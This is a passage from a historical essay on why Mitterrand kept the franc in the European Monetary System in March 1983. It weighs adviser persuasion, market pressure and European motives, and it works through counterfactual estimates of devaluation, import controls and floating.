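According to Attali's published diary, the supporters of floating the franc wanted to do so in order that the government could cut charges on companies and encourage investment. But their reasons differed. Riboud and Servan-Schreiber mainly wanted to free French companies from European constraints, while Bérégovoy, Fabius and Chevènement cared more about loosening the EMS's limits on monetary policy.

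Boublil was closer to the original programme. In December 1982 he argued that the budget deficit could rise from 3 to 4 per cent of national product over two years, an increase of roughly 36 billion francs a year. He wanted France to hold out until growth resumed abroad and raised French exports. Salzmann, who attended the meetings, later wrote that the members did not all have the same objective.

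Some evening visitors also wanted to openly blame Europe, and West Germany in particular, for France's change of policy. This might have helped the government with left-wing voters, but it would have damaged relations with the country whose help France most needed.

Mitterrand listened to them because he shared some of their views. He disliked the EMS, which he thought left France without control of its own policy and benefited Germany. He also distrusted financiers and technocrats. Guigou recalled that he knew how often she and her colleagues met to refine their arguments, and that he thought they agreed because they had gone to the same school and came from the same background.

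### From the municipal elections to the speech of 23 March

Mitterrand was seriously considering a float before the elections. On 25 February he asked Stasse for the statement Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had used as finance minister to justify taking the franc out of the snake in January 1974. Mitterrand had presumably begun to think about how he would explain an exit to the public.

Mitterrand's advisers stepped up their efforts to stop him. On 3 March Stasse wrote that floating the franc would tighten the constraints on France rather than create more freedom of action, because it would worsen foreign trade and raise prices. The next day he sent Bérégovoy a handwritten letter about leaving the EMS, "in a personal and very friendly capacity". Guigou had lunch that day with Peyrelevade, from the prime minister's office, and Lagayette, from the finance ministry, and took seven pages of notes.

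On Sunday 6 March the left lost the first round of the municipal elections, and Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats won the West German general election. The mark rose sharply and the franc fell sharply. By 8 March Guigou had a detailed paper in her files on how to leave the EMS.

After the second round on 13 March, Mitterrand began a week of intensive consultations. The argument became public the next day, when Serge July described it in the newspaper *Libération*. Riboud, who owned shares in the paper, and Attali, on the other side, were both keeping July informed.

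Védrine writes that Mitterrand weighed the two options for four days, which he considers short for so important a choice. Mitterrand then kept up a "tactical indecision" to get as much as possible from the Germans. If the four days began with the consultations, he had made up his mind by about 17 March, before the finance ministers met in Brussels on the 19th. Hiding his decision made sense because West Germany had more reason to revalue the mark if it believed France might otherwise leave.

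The supporters of floating lost two of their most important ministers, Fabius and Bérégovoy, during these days. As the story is usually told, Mitterrand sent Fabius to ask Michel Camdessus, the head of the Treasury, about the reserves. Camdessus replied that they were almost exhausted, and that leaving the EMS would bring a steep fall in the franc and much higher interest rates. Fabius then stopped arguing for a float. Bérégovoy backed away too, and according to the journalists Pierre Favier and Michel Martin-Roland, Mitterrand concluded that the supporters of leaving were inconsistent.

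The story is plausible. Guigou had reported in January that all the reserves were borrowed, but in confidential notes, and Fabius, who was in charge of the budget rather than the currency, may not have known how bad the position was. Still, the conversation was probably not the only thing that changed minds. *Interview with Michel Camdessus* (Camdessus and Danescu, 2015) traces Mitterrand's decision to Delors's advice.

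The views of Delors and Mauroy also mattered in practice. Guigou recalled that Mauroy took time to form his opinion but was very clear with Mitterrand once Delors and his own advisers had persuaded him. To float the franc, Mitterrand would have had to overrule both his prime minister and his finance minister, or replace them in the middle of a currency crisis.

On 21 March, as ministers in Brussels agreed on the third devaluation, Mitterrand decided to keep the franc in the EMS and accepted further austerity. He had not yet settled the contents of the austerity plan when Stasse wrote to Fabius on 22 March to pass on a few last messages. In his televised speech the next evening, Mitterrand said he did not want to isolate France from the European Community, and that the country had to fight unemployment, inflation and the external deficit.

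### Where the memoirs and the archives differ

Much of what people know about these weeks comes from *La Décennie Mitterrand*, a 1990 book by the journalists Favier and Martin-Roland. They interviewed most of the participants and saw confidential papers. But Fulla notes that they gave little context for the documents they cited and made a number of mistakes. He quotes the historian Matthieu Tracol, who found that participants later cited the book to support their own recollections, even where it was wrong.

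Védrine's memoir shows this dependence. He worked at the Élysée in 1983, yet for the consultations of 13 to 21 March he refers readers to Favier and Martin-Roland and to Attali. Several memoirs that agree about those days may therefore be repeating one source.

Some participants also had political reasons to stress March 1983. Delors presented himself as the forerunner of austerity in a book of interviews in 1985 and again in 1994, when he was a possible candidate for president. He emphasised the March 1983 plan, which his own staff and Mitterrand's advisers had drafted, over the June 1982 plan, which was mainly the work of Mauroy's staff. According to the archives, Mauroy's office had a larger role and austerity began earlier.

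The most surprising contradiction concerns Stasse. The political scientist Matus Halas found notes from late July 1983 in which Stasse urged Mitterrand to leave the EMS. Stasse argued that the success of the March measures had created an opportunity to leave. He suggested doing so discreetly during the summer break, then modernising French industry free of European monetary constraints. He added that Guigou agreed with him. When Halas asked Stasse and Bianco about the notes, both insisted that they did not remember them.

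Fulla, who reports the discovery, uses it to warn historians against relying on interviews. The discovery also changes the meaning of the advisers' position in March. Stasse may have opposed leaving while reserves were low and the franc was under attack, but found it acceptable once the attack had passed. Sautter's warning in January was also about what would happen if the franc left "now".

Witnesses disagree about whether Mitterrand really hesitated. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy report that some remember him as undecided to the end. Others believe he had always meant to stay in the European Monetary System and, for tactical reasons, humoured those who wanted to leave. His request for Giscard's statement is evidence of real hesitation, because he made it privately, in writing, more than three weeks before the Brussels talks. The request does not rule out a bluff in the last few days, and Védrine's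 account allows for both the hesitation and the bluff.

### Two studies of the advisers

Eloire and Dallery based their study on the files of four of Mitterrand's advisers: Stasse, Guigou, Sautter and Bianco. They visited the national archives four times between March 2017 and January 2018 and took notes, because the archives did not allow copies or photographs. They kept about 170 documents and analysed 46 closely, looking at which indicators each writer cited, which goals and theories each relied on, and how the disputes developed.

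They concluded that the advisers who supported austerity used three common methods of persuasion. They stressed that France was out of step with other countries, chose trade figures that made the deficit look alarming, and changed the aim of policy. Governments usually treat the exchange rate as a tool, and lower it to help exports or growth. Stasse reversed this in March 1982, when he recommended a tight budget on the grounds that only rigour could protect the franc. Keeping the franc in the EMS became a goal, and the budget became a means of achieving it.

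The choice of files probably makes this group look more important than it was. All four advisers supported staying in the EMS, and people naturally keep the notes they exchange with their allies. Boublil's views appear mainly in notes he sent to his opponents. His own files are also in the presidential archives, and a study based on them might have found more coordination among the supporters of floating.

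In his notes of July 1983, four months after the March decision, Stasse proposed leaving the EMS. This also counts against the idea that membership had become a goal in itself. He may have treated it as a temporary priority until the reserves recovered.

The earlier study, by Eloire alone, used the same collection of about 170 documents, along with biographical directories and more than thirty memoirs, biographies and works of journalism. He listed everyone who had taken a position in the argument, 34 people in all, and recorded their age, education, career and party activity. He then used multiple correspondence analysis, a statistical method that places people with similar characteristics close together on a map.

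The clearest division on the map was between younger graduates of the elite state schools, with careers in the senior civil service, and older people without that background. People also divided clearly by whether they held posts in the Socialist Party. Support for austerity began among the young civil servants and spread first to people like them. Mauroy and Delors, who were older politicians, joined in 1982, but both had already doubted the programme before the election.

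To map working ties, Eloire counted two people as connected if they worked in the same office at the same time, or if memoirs described them as allies or friends. The last row of the table is calculated from his index, which is the number of ties between offices minus the number within them, divided by the total number of ties.

| | May 1981 | June 1982 | March 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For stimulus and a large devaluation | 14 | 11 | 9 |
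| For austerity | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| No known position | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| For leaving the EMS | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Against leaving the EMS | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Working ties among the 34 people | 67 | 76 | 89 |
| Share of ties between different offices | 22.5% | 27.5% | 60.5% |

The austerity camp gained 15 members, while the stimulus camp lost only five. Two-thirds of the austerity camp's growth corresponds to a fall in the number of people whose views are unknown. Some of its new supporters may already have favoured austerity in 1981 without leaving any record of it.

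Between May 1981 and March 1983, the share of pairs of austerity supporters who had working ties with each other rose from 11 to 36 per cent. Among supporters of the alternative, it fell from 24 to 20 per cent. Eloire concludes that the austerity camp won partly because it had become a closely connected group across three offices. He also considers it decisive that Attali, Fabius and Rocard, who combined elite training with political standing, came over to that side.

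Part of the contrast between the two camps comes from how Eloire counted ties. He treated the five austerity advisers at the Élysée as connected, but did not automatically connect the evening visitors with one another, although they met for months. His reason was that they were a varied group and he had found no sign that they worked together outside their meetings with Mitterrand. He may well be right, but their lower score results partly from this assumption.

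The ties also do not prove that advisers persuaded one another. Peyrelevade recalled that after the failed devaluation of October 1981 he sought allies in Delors, Stasse and Lagayette to counter Attali's influence on the president. In this case, people agreed before they formed a tie. The two studies show convincingly that the opponents of floating were well organised, but they share an author and an archive, so they do not independently confirm each other.

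### Market pressure, ideology or persuasion?

Market pressure forced Mitterrand to decide in March 1983 because France could not keep both its existing policy and the old exchange rate. The threat that France would need an IMF loan was also credible, since Britain and Italy had both needed one in the 1970s.

Eloire and Dallery object that the external constraint was already easing in 1983, as growth resumed in the United States and West Germany. But they accept that the signs were much harder to see at the time.

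But market pressure did not settle the choice between staying in the EMS and floating the franc. Traders expected a cheaper franc, and either option would have lowered it. The state of the reserves made floating dangerous and apparently changed Fabius's mind. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy nevertheless think France could have coped with the economic consequences of leaving the EMS, and call the decision to stay more political than economic.

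Another explanation is that France's leaders had converted to free-market ideas. In an influential 1994 chapter, the political scientist Bruno Jobert and the economist Bruno Théret argued that senior finance ministry officials had adopted neoliberal and monetarist views in the late 1970s. Monetarists believe that governments control inflation mainly by controlling the money supply. In their account, these officials, rather than elected politicians, inspired the turn of 1983.

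The advisers' papers give this theory little support. In March 1983 Guigou listed the differences between British and French policy in two columns, "Thatcher" and "Us". Under "Us" she put protecting the purchasing power of people on low incomes, reducing unemployment, and measures that applied to the self-employed as well as employees and to capital as well as labour. The list is weak evidence by itself, because she was preparing arguments to defend the government. Private remarks are stronger evidence. In October 1983 de Foucauld complained in a note about people calling him a monetarist, and in November Stasse wrote on a Treasury paper, "long live monetarism, the exact science!"

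Stasse had no consistent theory to convert to. In May 1983 he wrote that supply creates demand, an argument against Keynesian stimulus, but in another note that year he explained inflation by excess demand, as a Keynesian would.

Fulla finds that the officials' model was West Germany, with its low inflation and controlled public deficit. In March 1982 the finance ministry's forecasters had praised "the German example" in a paper on public finances. Many of these officials had already favoured tight budgets before Mitterrand came to power. Boublil complained in April 1982 that the budget department would not accept the new policy, and that its staff had learned their approach under the previous government.

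Priorities did change, even without a new doctrine. The Socialist programme had put jobs first. By November 1981 Daniel Lebègue, an adviser to Mauroy, was naming two priorities, employment and inflation. In April 1982 his colleague Jacques Fournier warned that going further in this direction could mean abandoning the original priority, jobs. In the plan of June 1982, inflation came first.

Persuasion by advisers explains how an option that Mitterrand liked lost nearly all its support around him, which market pressure and ideology do not explain. The advisers warned him repeatedly and lobbied wavering ministers one by one. The evening visitors did not produce an equally solid alternative. Chevènement admitted to Favier in 1989 that he, Riboud, Fabius and Bérégovoy had not worked out their policy in enough detail. He thought Mitterrand had chosen the conventional option for fear that the left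 would lose power for good if the alternative failed.

Even so, good organisation would probably not have been enough if the reserves had not been so low. Mitterrand knew that the advisers were working together, so he discounted their agreement, but they could point to facts he could check, such as the amount France had borrowed and the losses of the Banque de France. Eloire and Dallery also conclude that no single factor explains the decision.

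### Europe and the missiles

Mitterrand had his own reason to stay in the EMS. According to Attali, he said in February 1983 that he was torn between two ambitions, building Europe and social justice, and that the EMS was necessary for the first but limited what he could do for the second. Attali had opposed leaving and published the remark ten years later, so the wording may not be exact. But in Attali's account, Mitterrand was unusually frank about the drawback of staying and did not present the choice as an economic necessity.

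Mitterrand's interest in Europe predated the currency crisis. Védrine dates its first concrete sign to June 1982, when the president visited Madrid and indicated that he wanted to resolve the dispute over France's blocking of Spain's entry into the Community.

Mitterrand also had a security reason to stay close to West Germany. The Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 nuclear missiles aimed at western Europe, and NATO planned to station American missiles in response, despite strong opposition from the West German public. On 20 January 1983 he told the Bundestag, the West German parliament, that West Germany should accept them. CVCE's *The consolidation of the ‘Franco-German duo’ (1982–1989)* treats this speech as an early sign of his political support for Kohl.

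The historian Frédéric Bozo, whose argument Fulla summarises, connects the decision to keep the franc in the EMS with the missile dispute. The dispute had weakened West German confidence in European institutions, and by staying in the EMS Mitterrand showed Kohl's government that France was still committed to them. Leaving two months after the Bundestag speech, and blaming Germany for it, would have undercut that message. The connection is an inference from the timing and from Mitterrand's known priorities, but a reasonable one, because he ranked politics above economics and openly distrusted economic forecasts.

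According to Lionel Jospin, who led the Socialist Party at the time, Mitterrand decided against leaving because he felt it would be a dramatic gamble with no guarantee of improving the trade balance, and because he wanted to conduct a major European policy. Jospin added that Mitterrand's later actions help explain the choice of March 1983. Védrine agrees, and argues that no European country would have followed France from 1984 to 1992 if France had gone its own way in 1983.

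These judgements rely partly on hindsight, since a president who had floated the franc might have found other ways to work with Kohl. But the Madrid visit and the Bundestag speech came before the decision, so Mitterrand did not invent the European motive afterwards to make austerity easier to accept. With the reserves low and his ministers abandoning the alternative, that motive was probably decisive in keeping the franc in the European Monetary System. Jospin also remembered that Mitterrand disliked the result and felt he was submitting to a penalty imposed from abroad.

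## Could France have left the EMS and kept its programme?

France could have left the EMS in 1983 or earlier and lived with the consequences. But leaving would probably not have saved the expansion, because every alternative ministers and advisers discussed needed restraint on French incomes, patient foreign lenders, or both.

Lombard (1995), in *A Re-examination of the Reasons for the Failure of Keynesian Expansionary Policies*, considers two explanations for why the French stimulus failed. Either such policies no longer worked in the conditions of the 1980s, or the government carried out a workable policy badly and was too reluctant to act outside the EMS guidelines. If the second explanation is right, a different currency policy should have had a good chance of working at some point. The table compares four dates when people in or near the government favoured such a change.

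| Date | Foreign currency | Demand abroad | Protection against higher import prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | Official position up to $10 billion stronger than at the end of 1982 | About to weaken, with world trade shrinking in 1982 | None, and the minimum wage was about to rise |
| June 1982 | Reserves falling, with the $4 billion bank loan still to come | Weak until 1983 | Freeze on prices and incomes |
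| March 1983 | Reserves other than gold entirely borrowed | Starting to recover | Limits on pay rises, but the freeze was over |
| July 1983 | Reserves recovering, partly thanks to the Community's loan | Recovering | Limits on pay rises and the March austerity plan |

France did not have usable reserves, growing export markets and pay restraint at the same time until July 1983. By then the government had given up the expansion.

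### A large devaluation in May 1981

The economist Jean Denizet thought France should have devalued by 15 to 20 per cent in the summer of 1981. The franc fell 23 per cent against the mark over the next two years anyway, so the devaluation he proposed would have been earlier but no larger.

Devaluing early would have spared the reserves that the Banque de France sold that summer. The gains in trade would also have arrived in the second half of 1982, when France badly needed them.

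But the advantage would not have lasted long. With French prices rising by 14 per cent a year and a neighbour's by 6 per cent, a 15 per cent devaluation loses its effect on relative prices in a little over two years, and a 20 per cent devaluation in about three. The franc was already overvalued, so part of the devaluation would have offset past inflation.

Eloire and Dallery contrast the devaluations of 1958 and 1969, after which French trade recovered quickly, with the three EMS devaluations, which came to only about 11 per cent. They give figures of 20 and 17.5 per cent for the earlier two, but these seem to belong to 1957 and 1958. The official price of a dollar rose by 20 per cent in 1957, from 350 old francs to 420, and by 17.5 per cent in December 1958, to about 494. In August 1969 it rose by only 12.5 per cent, from 4.94 new francs to 5.55.

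The contrast also leaves out the revaluations of the mark. West Germany revalued by about 9 per cent in October 1969, which, combined with the franc's devaluation, made the mark about 23 per cent more expensive in francs that year. Between October 1981 and March 1983 it became 30 per cent more expensive. The EMS devaluations were large enough by the standard of 1969, at least against France's main competitor. They were less effective because they came in three steps, during a world slump, and French costs kept rising between them.

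Western Europe was growing fast in 1959 and 1970, and French governments had restrained demand around both devaluations. Neither condition held in May 1981. A devaluation works partly by making wages buy less, but the government was about to raise the minimum wage and basic benefits. It could have devalued and postponed the increases for a year, but it would have begun its term by breaking its best-known promises.

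A more recent precedent, from 1973 to 1976, was less encouraging. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry describe a vicious circle in which inflation weakened the franc and the weaker franc raised inflation. French employers still remembered the devaluations of 1958 and 1969 as successes and assumed that exchange-rate changes would offset any difference in inflation. Firms that count on a devaluation to restore their competitiveness have less reason to resist pay claims, so this confidence probably made devaluations less effective.

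France's partners would have been another obstacle. In October 1981 they agreed to make the mark 8.8 per cent more expensive in francs, but Denizet's proposal implied a rise of 18 to 25 per cent. France would probably have had to act alone and leave the bands for a time, as the *Projet socialiste* had expected.

Even so, May 1981 was probably the best time for a large devaluation, because France still had its own reserves. Devaluing then might have let the expansion continue into 1983 with more foreign currency left, provided that wages did not catch up with import prices first.

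### Import controls

The *Projet socialiste* also called for measured protectionism. Unlike a devaluation, import controls reduce the need for foreign currency without making oil more expensive.

The Treaty of Rome banned tariffs and quotas between Community members, but let a country in a sudden balance of payments crisis take temporary protective measures. The other governments could order it to change or withdraw them. France used this exception to impose import quotas in 1968. In 1982 it could probably have done so again for some months, but not for the several years the programme needed.

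The quotas would also have had to be severe. France imported about 870 billion francs' worth of goods in 1982, and its net energy bill was 178 billion. To close its trade deficit of 102 billion without using less energy, it would have had to cut other imports by about 15 per cent. But French factories needed foreign machines and parts to raise output. If the government had exempted half of non-energy imports, it would have had to cut the other half by 30 per cent.

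Other countries could have retaliated against import controls. French exports were worth about 768 billion francs, so losing 5 per cent would have cost 38 billion, over a third of what the controls were meant to save. France also needed the same governments to agree to realignments and, in May 1983, to lend it money. Controls on a few consumer goods might have given France more time, but controls strict enough to protect the whole expansion would have risked that help.

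### Holding on until demand recovered abroad

Boublil hoped to hold out until growth abroad revived French exports. That growth returned in 1983 and strengthened in 1984. According to Eloire and Dallery, US GDP grew by 7.2 per cent in 1984 and the volume of American imports by 24.3 per cent. West German GDP grew by 2.8 per cent and French exports by 6.8 per cent.

Eloire and Dallery conclude that waiting could have worked, because a recovery abroad would have helped exports more than any devaluation and because the effect of the 1981 measures on French imports was fading.

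A simple projection shows how much money France would have needed in the meantime. It assumes that exports grew as they actually did, import volumes kept rising by 3.6 per cent a year as in 1982, and prices stayed the same. The table gives the results in billions of francs.

| | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | Total, 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports if France waits | 768 | 804 | 859 | |
| Imports if France waits | 870 | 901 | 934 | |
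| Deficit if France waits | 102 | 97 | 75 | 172 |
| Actual deficit | 102 | 62.5 | 35.9 | 98 |

The projection is too pessimistic if French imports would have slowed by themselves. It is too optimistic about exports, which also benefited from the March 1983 devaluation and from weak demand at home, since firms that sell less in France try harder to sell abroad. It also leaves out the dollar's continuing rise.

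On these figures, the deficit would have shrunk only slowly. To cover it, France would have needed about 86 billion francs a year for two years, close to the 90 billion that Guigou said it had borrowed abroad in 1982. A surplus on services would have covered part of this. But France would also have needed money for capital outflows, which continuing the expansion would probably have increased.

Lenders might well have financed France for another year, since its public debt was low and it could have pledged its gold. But they would have had little reason to do so without conditions, because they could see that France was borrowing to postpone a change of policy. Even with the loans, France would have had to devalue at least once more, because its inflation was still far above West Germany's in March 1983.

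The government also tried to bring the recovery forward. Fulla describes a meeting in January 1983 at which Mauroy and the prime ministers of Spain, Austria, Sweden, Greece, Finland and Senegal called for a worldwide stimulus. Those economies were too small to make much difference to French exports, so the plan needed the United States and West Germany. West Germany had agreed to a joint stimulus in 1978 at President Carter's request, and according to Fulla it then ran into difficulties similar to France's after 1981. It was unlikely to try again while it was bringing inflation down.

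### Floating the franc

According to Mitchell's *Options for Europe*, France could in March 1983 either float the franc and keep control of its domestic policy, or stay in the EMS and follow the Bundesbank.

A float would have freed the Banque de France from having to sell marks at a fixed price to anyone who wanted them. Speculators would have lost a nearly safe bet, because a floating currency can rise as well as fall. But France would still have needed dollars for oil and for interest on its foreign debt. If it had been unable to borrow them, the franc would have fallen until French residents bought fewer imports or foreigners bought more French goods and assets.

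The damage from such a fall depends on what happens to wages. Suppose the franc loses 20 per cent of its value, so that foreign currency costs 25 per cent more, and import prices rise by the full 25 per cent. Let *m* be the share of consumer spending that goes on imports and *s* the rise in import prices. Prices first rise by *m* × *s*. Workers then obtain higher pay and firms raise their prices, so that a fraction *k* of any rise in consumer prices feeds into domestic costs. The total rise in consumer prices, *p*, satisfies

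*p* = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *k* × *p*,

which gives

*p* = *m* × *s* / (1 − (1 − *m*) × *k*).

The table uses an assumed *m* of one-fifth, a little below the share of imports in French GDP. Inflation from other causes would be additional. The last column shows how much more expensive imports remain relative to French goods once the process has finished.

| Share of price rises passed into domestic costs (*k*) | Extra rise in consumer prices, franc down 15% | Extra rise in consumer prices, franc down 20% | Price advantage left, franc down 20% |
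|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 5.0% | 25% |
| Half | 5.9% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Four-fifths | 9.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| All | 17.6% | 25.0% | 0 |

If pay and domestic prices fully follow the cost of living, the franc's fall produces only inflation. That adjustment takes perhaps two or three years, so exporters gain for a while. But a floating franc could fall again as French inflation rose, which would restart the process. France had been through this cycle between 1973 and 1976.

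By 1983 the government had a way to keep wages from rising in step with prices. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry describe a "Delors rule" that tied public-sector pay to the government's inflation target instead of actual inflation, which was much higher. Most private employers adopted the rule too. Statistical estimates suggest that this policy was briefly but decisively effective in 1982–83. A government that could hold down pay inside the EMS could perhaps have done so outside it, so wage indexation was a weaker objection to floating the franc in March 1983 than it had been in 1981.

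This estimate of the effect on trade assumes that half of any price rise feeds into domestic costs, and that exporters raise their franc prices by 10 per cent, partly to cover higher costs and partly to increase profits. Their foreign-currency prices then fall by 12 per cent. The figures start from French trade in 1982, in billions of francs, and hold growth in France and abroad constant.

| | Exports | Imports | Deficit | Deficit at the old exchange rate |
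|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 768 | 870 | 102 | 102 |
| New prices, same volumes | 845 | 1,088 | 243 | 194 |
| After 12 to 18 months, price elasticities of 0.4 | 885 | 1,001 | 115 | 92 |
| After 12 to 18 months, price elasticities of 0.6 | 906 | 957 | 51 | 41 |

The last column shows how much foreign currency France needs. Even with low elasticities, this amount eventually falls slightly. With elasticities of 0.6 it falls by more than half, and a recovery abroad would reduce it further. Eloire and Dallery suggest that a devaluation might also raise the elasticities over time, because more profitable firms invest and compete better.

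France would first have had to get through the period in the second row, when the deficit is almost twice its old level. Six months of this would have required about $6.5 billion more in foreign currency than six months at the 1982 deficit. That is more than France's official position lost in all of 1982. The franc's fall would also have added about 21 billion francs to the cost of repaying a foreign debt of $12 billion.

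The higher import bill is also a loss of income. If trade volumes don't change, France pays 217 billion francs more for imports after a 20 per cent fall in the franc, and receives 77 billion more for exports. The net loss is about 141 billion, or almost 4 per cent of GDP, compared with 65 billion for the March 1983 austerity plan. Most people expected a smaller fall, so the 10 per cent that Sautter predicted is a fairer test. By the same method, the loss is then about 63 billion, nearly equal to the austerity plan.

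A float would therefore have reduced French purchasing power by about as much as Delors's plan did, through higher prices instead of taxes and spending cuts. Staying in the EMS also meant devaluing, but by less, and to a rate that partner countries had agreed to defend.

### The prospect of an IMF programme

If France had floated the franc and been unable to find the extra foreign currency, it would have had to ask the Community or the IMF for it. In December 1982, Sautter called leaving the EMS the worst solution. He predicted it would widen the external deficit and end in a depression imposed by the IMF. In January he wrote that it would mean giving up France's independence, which he would not accept.

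The scenario supports his view of the first year. Eloire and Dallery also accept that France might have needed IMF help in the short term, although they think the deficit would have closed later. A private lender would have had to believe that forecast while the published trade figures were getting worse. Warlouzet's work in foreign archives suggests that Mitterrand's advisers did not invent the fear of the IMF to frighten him.

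It is less clear that an IMF programme would have been harsher than what France did anyway. The IMF normally asked borrowers to limit budget deficits and credit growth, and the March 1983 plan already set similar limits. Under an IMF programme, however, France would have had to negotiate those limits with its lender and show regularly that it was meeting them. It might also have had to change measures that Mauroy wanted to protect, such as state funding for the nationalised companies. The IMF threatened the government's control over austerity more than it threatened the expansion, which France could not have financed without a lender.

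### Leaving after the crisis

The strongest statements in favour of leaving came after March 1983. Rocard, the planning minister, had commissioned a report from the American economist Robert Eisner, who delivered it in July. (Eloire and Dallery quote it from a later book by Bruno Amable.) Eisner thought that an obsession with the balance of payments had led France into ill-advised austerity, and that it should have let the franc float to encourage growth and investment. France's unemployment and growth were comparable to those of other developed countries, and he saw no sense in tying currencies together when economic policies diverged.

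Eisner added that France would have done better to threaten to leave. Mitterrand's show of indecision before the Brussels agreement amounted to such a threat, but France could not keep it up for long because it also gave holders of francs a strong reason to sell.

In notes written in late July, Stasse urged Mitterrand to leave the EMS. The notes are good evidence that a well-informed opponent of floating the franc no longer thought it dangerous. They do not show that France could have kept its original programme, since his reason for leaving was that the March measures had worked.

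Denizet made a similar argument to French officials in October. He called the EMS a machine for dramatising the inevitable, because governments with different policies had to turn every necessary change in exchange rates into a crisis. He did not expect the franc to fall far if France left at the end of 1983. He could have been wrong, and other members might have resented France for leaving months after borrowing from the Community. But low reserves had been the main practical objection to floating in March, and the reserves were now much stronger.

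Later research also weakens one argument for staying. Economists often expect a fixed exchange rate to make a government's promise to reduce inflation more believable, so that wage growth slows without a large rise in unemployment. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry report that Olivier Blanchard and Pierre-Alain Muet looked for this effect in 1993 and did not find it. After allowing for the pay policy of 1983–84, they found that French wages behaved in much the same way from 1970 to 1990. Rough comparisons by Paul de Grauwe in 1989 suggested that lowering inflation did more economic harm in France than in OECD countries outside the EMS bands.

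Lombard (1994) goes further and blames persistent French unemployment mainly on slow growth, caused by policies to reduce inflation and hold the franc's exchange rate. Between 1979 and 1987 the standardised unemployment rate rose from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent in France, but only from 5.8 to 6.1 per cent in the United States. The comparison with West Germany supports this argument less well, because unemployment there nearly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2 per cent, although the country had the strongest currency in the system and no need to defend it. Tight policy raised unemployment in both France and West Germany, and the exchange rate explains only part of the French increase.

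This suggests that France gave up a lot to stay in the EMS after March 1983 and gained less from it than supporters of a fixed exchange rate expected. It does not make floating the franc in March 1983 look any less risky.

### What markets ruled out and what they made costly

France could not hold the June 1982 exchange rate against the markets while its prices rose faster than West Germany's and its reserves were borrowed. No French policy could have changed that by March 1983. An austerity plan in autumn 1982 might have postponed the third devaluation, but it would have ended the expansion sooner.

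They also nearly ruled out another two years of French demand growing faster than demand abroad. France could have attempted this only with a lender that asked for no change of policy, and there is no sign that one existed. In this respect the reversal was forced, and it would have happened outside the EMS too, with inflation reducing demand in place of some of the tax increases.

France could have floated the franc in March 1983. This would probably have brought a sharp rise in import prices, a very difficult first year and perhaps an IMF loan, and a cautious president had good reason to avoid it. But France had floated twice in the 1970s, and its economy was large and not heavily indebted.

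The markets had even less to do with how the government shared out the cost of restraint. To reduce its need for foreign currency, France had to import less or export more. Lenders and currency traders did not particularly care whether it did so through a levy on incomes, a compulsory loan from taxpayers or cuts in public spending.

After the summer of 1983, market pressure no longer explains why the franc stayed in the EMS. The reserves were recovering, exports were growing, and one of the advisers who had argued hardest for staying had told Mitterrand that he could now leave quietly. Mitterrand kept the franc in the system anyway, probably for the same European reasons that had influenced him in March.

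## What was abandoned and what survived after March 1983

After March 1983 the French government gave up the economic policy of 1981 but kept most of the social reforms. Later governments of both left and right undid some of the rest.

| Policy of 1981–82 | What happened to it | Who changed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Raising demand | Ended | Mauroy, in steps from October 1981 to March 1983 |
| Pay rises in line with past inflation | Ended | Mauroy, from June 1982 |
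| Jobs as the first priority | Lower inflation came first | Mitterrand and Mauroy, from June 1982 |
| Fifth week of paid leave | Still in force | – |
| 39-hour week | Lasted, but the promised cut to 35 hours stalled | Jospin's government legislated for 35 hours from 1998 |
| Retirement at 60 | Lasted almost three decades | A right-wing government raised the age from 2010 |
| Higher basic benefits | Kept | – |
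| Tax on large fortunes | Abolished, then restored | Chirac in 1986, Rocard in 1988 |
| Nationalisations | Largely reversed | Right-wing governments in 1986–88 and from 1993 |
| Exchange controls | Removed | Governments of left and right, 1984–89 |

### The reforms that lasted

The right to a full pension at 60 took effect on 1 April 1983, a week after Delors presented his austerity plan. The Institut François Mitterrand reports that some people wanted to postpone the social reforms, but that the government never did. Employees needed 37.5 years of contributions to qualify, which put many women at a disadvantage. Ministers knew that the retirement of the post-war baby boomers would strain the system from 2005.

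The institute is right about the reforms already in law, but the government did drop some that were still to come, including the cut in the working week to 35 hours and the plan of the education minister, Alain Savary, for a single secular school system. Financial markets played no part in the retreat on schools, which followed huge demonstrations by supporters of private schools, most of them Catholic. Fulla counts those demonstrations among the causes of the Mauroy government's fall in July 1984.

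The governments of Mauroy, Fabius and Chirac all raised social benefits, because they wanted to soften the effects of industrial layoffs and because the unions still had some influence over social policy. Fulla calls the result "welfare without work". The Socialists had promised to create jobs, but they did more to support people who had lost theirs.

State ownership was less durable. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry report that at the end of 1982 nationalised firms had 24 per cent of French industry's turnover and 20 per cent of its employees. Between 1986 and 1988, Chirac's government sold twelve industrial firms and banks with 530,000 employees. The stock market crash of October 1987 slowed the sales, and Mitterrand's re-election in 1988 stopped them until 1993.

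Even then, ministers kept a good deal of control. They chose chief executives from the top of the civil service, reserved 15 to 30 per cent of the shares for selected French investors, and limited foreigners to 20 per cent.

Defenders of the nationalisations argue that the state rescued these companies and sold them at a profit. Lionel Zinsou, a former adviser to Fabius, told a conference at the Institut François Mitterrand that the companies had recovered financially within three years. But profit margins also rose in private firms, from about 25 per cent of value added to 32 per cent by 1986, so public ownership was not the only reason. The economist François Morin, who had advised Mauroy, said at the same conference that nationalisation had failed in its aim of making companies more democratic.

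### Lower inflation and higher unemployment

The table gives OECD figures in per cent. Inflation and unemployment are averages for the year.

| | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Inflation | 9.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Unemployment | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.5 |

The trade deficit fell to about a third of its 1982 level by 1984, and the current account was close to balance in 1984 and 1985. It moved into a small surplus in 1986 and back into deficit in 1987.

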